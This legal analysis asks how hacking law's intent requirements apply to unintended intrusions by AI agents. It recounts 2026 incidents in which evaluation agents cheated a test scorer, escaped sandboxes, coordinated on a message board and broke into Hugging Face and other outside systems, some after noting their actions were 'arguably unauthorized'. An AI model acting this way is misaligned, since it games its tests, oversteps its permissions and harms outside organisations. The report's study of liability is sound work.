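# Intent Standards and Strict Liability for Unintended Intrusions by AI Agents

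## How AI agents came to break into systems nobody told them to attack

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without the owners' permission and without anyone telling them to attack those systems. Hacking law fits such events badly because legislators wrote it for human intruders and it mostly punishes people who meant to break in. Positions in the debate that followed range from holding people liable only if they meant the break-in to happen or knew it was happening, to making the company responsible for the agent pay for the harm, whatever the company intended and however careful it was.

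### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it found intruders in the live systems behind that service. The intruders were AI agents running on models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of flawed software and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI said in a technical report of 26 August 2026 that it ran the test without the safeguards its commercial products carry, to measure what the models could do unrestrained. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence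 and never planned to release.

Persistence mattered because some tasks looked impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up. They left messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for anything that might help them pass.

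The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied the agents' transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They traced the main motive to the test's automated scorer. Many agents had already obtained a flag by cheating but expected the scorer to check how they had got it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check. OpenAI puts more stress on agents looking up solutions, but on both accounts the agents were cheating on the test.

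Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they had strayed from their task. One described the action against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. A prosecutor would treat similar notes by a human intruder as close to a confession, but the agents' notes are not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

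The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran their own commands. The agents gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials (passwords and digital keys), saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in the public models. By then, the company's staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement, but they did not know whose model had carried it out. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service, which OpenAI has not named.

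OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found some instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know of the message board or did not understand its significance. That may well be true, but it means some people in the company knew a good deal that those with the power to stop the tests did not.

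Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity inside its own research network, where agents had by then gained administrator access. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, contacted Hugging Face again and linked the agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

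### Where the accounts differ

California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks and, by its own claim, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report instead dates the discovery from the company's own alert of 19 July. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hugging Face's public notice came first but named no culprit, and identifying one took both companies' records. OpenAI's alert concerned agents loose in its own network, and nothing in its account suggests that any alarm at the company went off about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way.

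Accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted and how many agents took part. California says it lasted about two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says six days, probably because the message board was active from 8 to 13 July. It also notes that earlier accounts had assumed one or two agents, whereas METR found 700. California writes of "hundreds". The best available estimate is 700, but it comes from reconstructed records and counts each separate run of one of two models as an "agent".

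The independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. The public accounts of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, come from OpenAI itself and from California's allegations. The outcome under most legal standards would depend on those facts. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint is one side's case, but the alleged admission is specific, and a court can check whether OpenAI made it.

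### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported that in six of those runs a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, the earliest in April. Two had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

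Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. So when the models came across real companies, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs of that test, but it never stopped for that reason. A second model, Mythos 5, harmed a security company that it did not know existed. The third, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack.

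Anthropic describes these intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case. The contrast is fair for the models that never realised where they were but weaker for Opus 4.7, and it makes little difference to the companies whose systems the models entered.

In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal on 18 June. According to Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, OpenAI had given the agent a research task about public health spending. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, even in a simulation. The agent opened public and non-public files. Albanese said the breach exposed no personal information, and OpenAI identifies the system as a service for Medicare statistics, so calling the breach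 a theft of health records goes too far. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, through a generic public email address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had acted without authorisation and apologised. The model was for internal use only and, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

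Two days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Most of this activity was mild. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes agents reading public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and public census data. More seriously, Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on a Department of Education site and failed. It also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack remained the most severe event the company had seen.

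### Terms

An unintended intrusion occurs when an AI agent enters a computer system without permission and no person directed or wanted it to. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Australian cases qualify. The visits to the securities regulator's public pages probably do not, since anyone may read them, and the attempt on the Department of Education does not because it failed.

Whether an agent has broken into a computer system depends on authorization, meaning permission to use the system and the limits of that permission. A member of the public is authorized to read a government web page but not to open the files behind it. Sometimes the limits are less clear. Transluce found agents breaking sites' explicit usage policies, which may or may not make a visit legally unauthorized.

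The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs it; US bills often use the word "operator". OpenAI was both when it tested its own models. A company that rents a model from OpenAI and runs it is only a deployer, and OpenAI may know nothing about the task the model is given.

### Criminal and civil cases

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek prison or a fine. In a civil case, a person, company or public authority sues, usually has to show only that its claims are more likely than not to be true, and asks for money or a court order. The same break-in can lead to both kinds of case.

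The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both criminal prosecution and civil suits. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that it is a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorization and obtain information from it, and that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue. Because a civil claim requires a violation, a victim who sues under the CFAA faces much the same problem about intent as a prosecutor does. As of August 2026, according to the alert, no court had decided how to measure intent where an AI system had caused the intrusion.

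The US government has shown some interest in criminal prosecution. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to hack. That wording fits a person who deliberately uses an agent to break into a system much better than it fits a company whose test went wrong.

Other civil claims do not carry the CFAA's intent requirement. California sued under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, seeking penalties and a court order. Outside the courts, Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University told Hall that OpenAI should answer for the Australian breach even if its intent was unclear.

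### Four test cases

A rule that looks sensible for OpenAI may look too harsh or too weak when applied to someone else, so this report tests every legal standard against the same four situations.

In the laboratory test, a company evaluates its own model and the model attacks an outsider. The Hugging Face incident is a clear example. The company is both developer and deployer, has usually weakened the safeguards on purpose, and has told the agent to hack a target other than the one it attacked. Anthropic's incidents also belong here, although an outside firm supplied the test environment.

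In the hired tester case, a firm runs an agent against a client that has agreed to the attack, and the agent strays into a third party's system. Companies pay for such tests to find their weak points before criminals do. The client's consent covers only its own machines, and modern companies run much of their business on machines that others own. None of the 2026 disclosures matches this case exactly, but Anthropic's fictional company, which had the same name as a real one, shows how small a confusion can send an agent to the wrong address.

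Suppose an independent researcher uses an agent to look for security flaws. She wants to confirm that a flaw exists so she can report it, but the agent uses the flaw to copy a customer database. Because she meant to probe the system, her conduct fits the wording of hacking law more closely than OpenAI's did, although she may have only wanted to help. She probably has no lawyer or insurance.

An ordinary customer might give a general-purpose agent a harmless goal, and the agent might hack to reach it. The Australian breach is the closest real event because the task was harmless, but OpenAI was running an internal model, and it is uncertain whether a paying customer would see the same behaviour. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial systems would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its released safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both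 companies were judging their own systems after the fact. If they are right, this case should be rarer than the laboratory test. The customer also has less reason to expect a break-in than the people giving instructions in the other cases and, short of not using the agent, less power to prevent it.

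## What intent means in hacking law

Under an intent standard, people are liable only if they meant to do the forbidden act (purpose) or knew they were doing it (knowledge). Under the usual definitions, which appear in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a Supreme Court case about criminal threats, people act with purpose when they consciously desire a result, and with knowledge when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom may not want to delay anyone's treatment, but it knows the attack will do so. Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, is much less culpable than either.

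A crime usually has several parts, and the required mental state can differ from one part to the next. In hacking, the relevant parts are the access, the lack of authorization and the damage. An office worker who opens a colleague's files, wrongly believing she has permission, intends the access but does not know it is unauthorized. A student who guesses a professor's password to read an exam paper, and accidentally crashes the server, intends the access and knows it is unauthorized, but does not intend the damage.

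Most laws against unauthorized access require that the defendant knew of both the access and the lack of permission, according to the legal scholar Kerr in the *NYU Law Review*. He found that defendants had disputed their state of mind only under laws that also require damage, where they admitted breaking in knowingly but denied meaning any harm. When an AI agent breaks in unprompted, the dispute begins with the access itself, because perhaps no person intended it.

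### The federal offences

The CFAA is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Four of its provisions could bear on an unintended intrusion.

| Provision | What the person must do | Resulting harm | Mental state for that harm | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or go beyond authorization | Obtains information | None stated | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
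| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage | Intent | 10 years if the harm is serious; 20 years for serious bodily injury, or life for a death, caused knowingly or recklessly |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage | Recklessness | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage and loss | None | 1 year |

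Section 1030(a)(2) is the basic offence of breaking into a computer and obtaining information. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every machine on the internet, and it does not require the intruder to damage anything. The agents that downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face plainly obtained information, but a prosecutor could not point to a person who intentionally accessed Hugging Face's servers.

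Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access, so it covers someone who emails a virus. Starting an agent might well count as knowingly causing the transmission of commands, but the person who starts it must also intend the damage. The statute defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so on a plain reading many data thefts cause no damage.

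Section 1030(a)(5)(B) lowers the mental state required for damage to recklessness. Cohen and colleagues suggest a prosecutor could argue that a company disregards a known risk when it directs a capable model to exploit software flaws while the model's safeguards are off and it has some route to the internet. That may be recklessness about damage, but the provision also requires intentional unauthorized access, and turning off safeguards does not establish that intent.

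Section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires no mental state for damage or loss. A person who intentionally breaks in is liable for the resulting harm, even if they were careful and did not expect it. This is the closest the CFAA comes to strict liability, but it still requires an intentional break-in.

A company can be the defendant, since the statute defines "person" to include corporations. Victims can sue if the violation caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year or certain graver harms, such as a threat to public safety. Loss includes the cost of responding to the intrusion, so a firm in Hugging Face's position would probably meet the $5,000 threshold. It would still have to prove a violation, including intent. It could not avoid this by claiming that the software was carelessly built, because Congress barred CFAA suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware.

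### The Morris worm

Courts have already dealt with a program that did far more than its author wanted. In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was then. He gave the worm four ways into a machine. It could exploit a bug in the SEND MAIL email program or another in "finger demon", a program for looking up other users. It could also use a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, or it could guess passwords.

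Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a computer already had a copy before copying itself there. He worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they had one, so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh such report. That ratio was too high because the worm checked computers far more often than he had expected, and copies piled up.

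Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to disguise where it came from. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres around the country crashed or froze. When Morris saw this, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

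The provision then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes damage or blocks their use, resulting in a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage as well as the access, and that he had never meant to stop anyone using their computer. The government replied that a comma separated the word from the damage clause, so it applied only to the access. The judges did not think the comma settled the question and turned to the statute's history.

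The 1984 version had put "knowingly" in front of both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it in front of the access alone. The Senate committee's report explained the stricter word as a way to spare people who stumble into someone else's files, and to leave out access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". Morris could point to members of Congress who had called the offence "malicious damage", but the court gave more weight to the wording and structure and upheld the conviction because he had intended the access.

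Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorization, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley on the same network. The court disagreed because he had exploited holes in the mail program and finger demon, and had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

### Morris and the four test cases

Cohen and colleagues cite Morris in support of CFAA liability for the 2026 intrusions, because his worm spread and did damage without further direction from him. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court accepted, at an early stage, that car owners had adequately alleged intent even though the carmaker had not intended the damage its remote software update caused. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and the carmaker meant its update to enter customers' cars. Both cases are weakened as precedents here because the access was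 intended and only the damage was unexpected.

In the laboratory test, the access itself was unexpected. OpenAI's staff told agents to break into a target inside the sandbox, and nobody told them to leave the sandbox. A prosecutor might answer that a defendant need not intend to enter a particular machine. Morris did not choose which computers his worm would reach, and OpenAI certainly meant its agents to break into something. But Morris wanted to enter machines he had no right to use, while OpenAI wanted its agents to enter a machine of its own. A hunter who fires at a deer and hits a walker behind it meant to shoot, but not to shoot a person. The hunter may still have been reckless or careless, but those are separate standards.

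Anthropic's worst incident is slightly different. The fictional target shared a real company's name, so in some sense a person pointed the model at the right address. The people who set up the test then resemble the office worker with the colleague's files. They may have intended the access but did not know it was unauthorized.

The hired testing firm is in much the same position as long as it believes that every machine its agent touches belongs to the client. That defence fails once someone at the firm notices that an address belongs to a third party and lets the agent continue. The ordinary customer who gave an agent a harmless goal has neither purpose nor knowledge.

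Of the four, the independent researcher comes closest to Morris because she means to probe a system and knows she has no permission. Section 1030(a)(2) specifies no mental state for obtaining information, so she has a weak defence if she argues that she never wanted the agent to copy the customer database. If the agent corrupts files along the way, she is liable for that too under (a)(5)(C). She intended less harm than Morris did, and far less than the agents in the Hugging Face case did, but she fits the offence better than OpenAI does.

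Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports this remark alongside the view of Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not look to a CFAA charge under the current statute. Both can be right. Ohm's substitution shows that the conduct was criminal in kind, but it establishes criminal intent only if the law treats an agent as it treats an employee.

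In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way to assess intent when an AI agent has no mind. They argue that an agent's independence hides the human choices behind it, so courts should examine its behavior and treat its pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent. They present this as an evidentiary tool for tracing blame back to people. It might not help in the laboratory test, though, because the agents were trying to get a better score by cheating, a goal OpenAI's staff had not chosen.

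### What prosecutors must prove

Under *9-48.000*, the section of the Justice Department's manual on the CFAA, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors may not charge access without authorization unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knew those facts at the time of the conduct, so learning about the intrusion a week later is not enough.

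The manual lists ways to prove it: technology meant to keep people out, messages telling the defendant to stay away, or the defendant's own statements and behaviour. If a person had done what the agents did at Hugging Face, the proof would be easy, because the servers had access controls and some agents wrote down their doubts. But the defendant would be OpenAI or one of its employees, and the evidence would have to show what those people knew between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, nobody there yet knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face.

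The policy does not bind private plaintiffs, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and the department could rewrite it. Some of its other factors would favour prosecution, such as whether a case involves a new area of criminal activity or a novel technique, but these matter only once the evidence is strong enough to convict.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump also directed the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA, identity fraud and wire fraud laws, and other federal criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The directive, in Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly covers using AI agents to unlawfully access data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial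 Intelligence* (2026) lists this enforcement as an ongoing task with no due date.

Lawyers differ on how much the order matters. Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced guardrails may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, notes that the order does not widen the CFAA, and this is the better reading. The order's words "illegally" and "unlawfully" refer to existing offences, and a president cannot remove an element from a crime by order. Trump also signed it six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The order may make an investigation more likely, but the government would still have to prove the same elements.

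### Knowing that agents hack

By the autumn of 2026, companies could no longer say that nobody had seen an agent do this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organisation could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". The argument has four steps:

1. AI agents have broken into outsiders' systems several times, and the companies that ran them have found out.
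2. A company that runs similar agents afterwards is aware that they can break in.
3. A company that is aware its agents can break in, and runs them anyway, knows that they will.
4. That knowledge satisfies hacking law.

The first step is true. The second is largely true, though the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in August that the events OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed arose from different failures of control, all in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. One company's misconfigured test environment is little evidence of whether another's sandbox will hold. That objection has been somewhat weaker since the Australian breach became public in September, because the agent there was doing a research task rather than a hacking test.

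The third step is the weak one, because it infers that agents will break in from the fact that they can. Knowledge means awareness that a result is practically certain. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At those odds, a person who starts a single run does not know that it will end in a break-in.

The argument is stronger when applied to a whole programme of tests. Suppose a company repeated all 141,006 runs without fixing anything, and each run carried the same independent chance of an intrusion. It should expect six more intrusions, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e⁻⁶, or over 99%. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six intrusions came from one test, and a company that repaired the fault would have reason to expect fewer. Even so, a developer that changed nothing could be close to certain that one of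 its agents would break in somewhere. It is doubtful that this amounts to knowing about the particular break-in. The law does not treat a firm that builds many skyscrapers as having knowingly killed a worker who dies, even if the firm was nearly sure that some worker would.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, which could strengthen the third step against the company. But an agent can escape its controls without entering anyone else's computer, so the inference would depend on what happened in those cases.

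The fourth step has its own problem because section 1030(a)(2) and the two access offences in (a)(5) require intentional access. The Second Circuit found that Congress chose "intentionally" in 1986 because "knowingly" might cover too much conduct. Courts do not always separate knowledge from intent, so a judge might accept practical certainty as intent, but this history makes that harder.

Wilful blindness can establish knowledge without practical certainty. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court (2011) considered the conduct of Pentalpha, a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether the design infringed any patent, without mentioning that it was a copy. The court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It rejected a looser test that required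 only deliberate indifference to a "known risk".

A company would meet the test if it strongly suspected that its agents were attacking outsiders and switched off the logs to avoid finding out. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation run after the June alert, and the leaders who restarted testing in July, may have been careless, perhaps badly so, but nothing disclosed so far shows that anyone deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird expect the doctrine to matter more where an organisation gives a capable agent a vague goal and deliberately avoids asking how the agent reaches it. They also note that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis when an agent acts in a way its operator never anticipated. Ignored warnings and disabled controls are both good evidence that the operator was aware of the risk, which recklessness requires.

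### The same question in other laws

British law separates the parts of the offence more clearly than the CFAA does. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access they intend is unauthorized and they know it. Liability depends on the access the person intended, even if they gained access to something else. In the laboratory test, the intended access was to the company's own target, so section 1 does not apply.

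Section 3 of the Act (*Computer misuse offences*) covers impairing a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorized. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, and the intention or recklessness need not relate to any particular computer. Those two rules would help a prosecutor pursue someone who knowingly releases an agent onto strangers' systems, but not someone who thought the agent was contained. Section 3ZA, the gravest offence, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage, and it also requires knowledge that the act was unauthorized.

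International instruments also require intent. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right, and lets them add conditions such as a dishonest purpose. EU Directive 2013/40 covers intentional access without right if the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble excludes people who did not know their access was unauthorised, as well as testers acting on a company's instructions.

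California's Penal Code section 502 is the broadest of these laws. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it, and it lets victims sue. "Causes" fits a company that launches an agent, and "knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally". Kajunju's argument would therefore be stronger under section 502 than under the CFAA, but it would still depend on treating awareness of a risk as knowledge of the access.

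### The case for keeping intent

Supporters of an intent standard have three main reasons, the first of which is fair blame. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a guilty mind separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most of criminal law. A conviction can also mean prison. An engineer who set up a test in good faith, and whose agent found a flaw nobody knew about, has done nothing resembling burglary.

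The principle of fair notice, that people should be able to tell from a law what it forbids, also weighs against reading "intentionally accesses" to include access that nobody intended. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in the Supreme Court's wilful blindness case, objected that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy", and this reading would go much further than the step he objected to. If Congress wants hacking law to cover unintended intrusions, it can say so in the statute, and *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that it may need to.

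The remaining reason is to protect people who make honest mistakes and people who would stop doing useful work for fear of making one. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court explained that speakers hold back lawful speech when they are unsure where the legal line falls, or worry about a court's error or the cost of a case. A mental-state requirement reduces this self-censorship. The court acknowledged that it also lets some guilty people escape because the state cannot prove what they thought. The ruling rests on the constitutional protection of speech and does not carry over to computer access, but the same worries could affect a firm deciding whether to run a security test.

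In the four test cases, the intent requirement protects the customer, the laboratory and the hired tester who made an honest mistake about a target. It does little for the independent researcher, who intended to get in and has to rely on prosecutors' policy of declining cases of good-faith research.

Fair blame and fair notice also matter less when a court is deciding only who pays for the damage. No one goes to prison for losing a civil suit, and a company can insure against one. But the CFAA lets victims sue only when someone has violated it. The intent requirement, which Congress designed to keep blameless people out of prison, therefore also denies a remedy under that statute to the owner of a system invaded by accident, who is at least as blameless.

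## Whose act it is: the agent's, the user's or the company's

Before a court can ask what a defendant intended, it must decide that the defendant did something, a step lawyers call attribution. In most hacking cases this is easy, because the person at the keyboard got into the computer and the parties argue only about whether that person had permission. When an AI agent gets in, the court could attribute the act to the agent, the user who gave it a task, or the company that built or runs it. If the court decides that the company did not enter the computer, the case against the company can end before anyone considers its intent.

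### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court to consider the question did so in a dispute over an AI agent that shops on Amazon. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser, on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon.

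Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502 of California's Penal Code. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, and Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival whose product undermined Amazon's advertising.

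On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court for northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case goes on. She found that Perplexity had probably entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

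Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social network, had Facebook users' permission to use their accounts and kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal, Wu compares a company in Power's position to a friend sent to shop for someone else, whom the shop can turn away even if the customer objects.

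On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out Amazon's injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), another law firm's alert, sets out the reasoning. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, accessing a computer means entering it. The judges found that Perplexity's own computers had not entered Amazon's, because the two never communicated directly. They also found that Perplexity had not entered by using the Assistant as its tool, because it was the user who had entered, with the Assistant's help.

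The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel as writing that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The panel did not overrule Power Ventures. It noted that the earlier judges had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had focused mostly on authorization. Power had also directly caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Perplexity reached Amazon only through the user's computer. Two companies that do similar things for their customers can therefore get different results depending on which machine sends the request.

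The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to prosecution for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting Perplexity. Yet under their own ruling, the shoppers are the ones who accessed Amazon. That did the shoppers little harm, because they had accounts and a right to log in. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, still wondered in a comment on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

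### What the panel left open

The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the panel also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a CFAA suit requires. The case continues in the trial court, where fuller evidence could change the outcome.

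The most important open question is how much control a developer needs before the law treats it as the one who enters. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists greater control by the company, greater autonomy in the agent, and direct contact between the company's servers and the target as facts that might change the result. The first two conflict in an unintended intrusion, because an agent that hacks unprompted has great autonomy and its developer has little control over it at that moment. Control would be a bad test, because it would give a developer that lost control of its agent a better defence than one that supervised its agent closely.

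Direct contact is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to responsibility. Wu points out that companies increasingly run agents on their own computers, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT carries out tasks on a virtual machine. Two customers could give the same instruction and have the same mishap, but the intruder would legally be the customer in one case and the AI provider in the other, because of a design choice neither customer could see.

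Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows a user's instructions would share the user's permission to enter, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product. This test works well for shopping but does little for the victim of an unintended intrusion. An agent that breaks into a website to finish a customer's task is still acting for the customer. The entry is unauthorized because the customer has no permission to share, but Wu also looks to the user for intent, and the customer did not intend the intrusion.

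### When a customer's agent breaks in

Suppose a customer asks an agent in her browser to collect figures on public health spending, and the agent exploits a flaw in a government website to open nonpublic files. If a court followed the Perplexity ruling closely, nobody would have violated the CFAA, because the agent is not a person, the company did not enter the site, and the customer entered it without meaning to.

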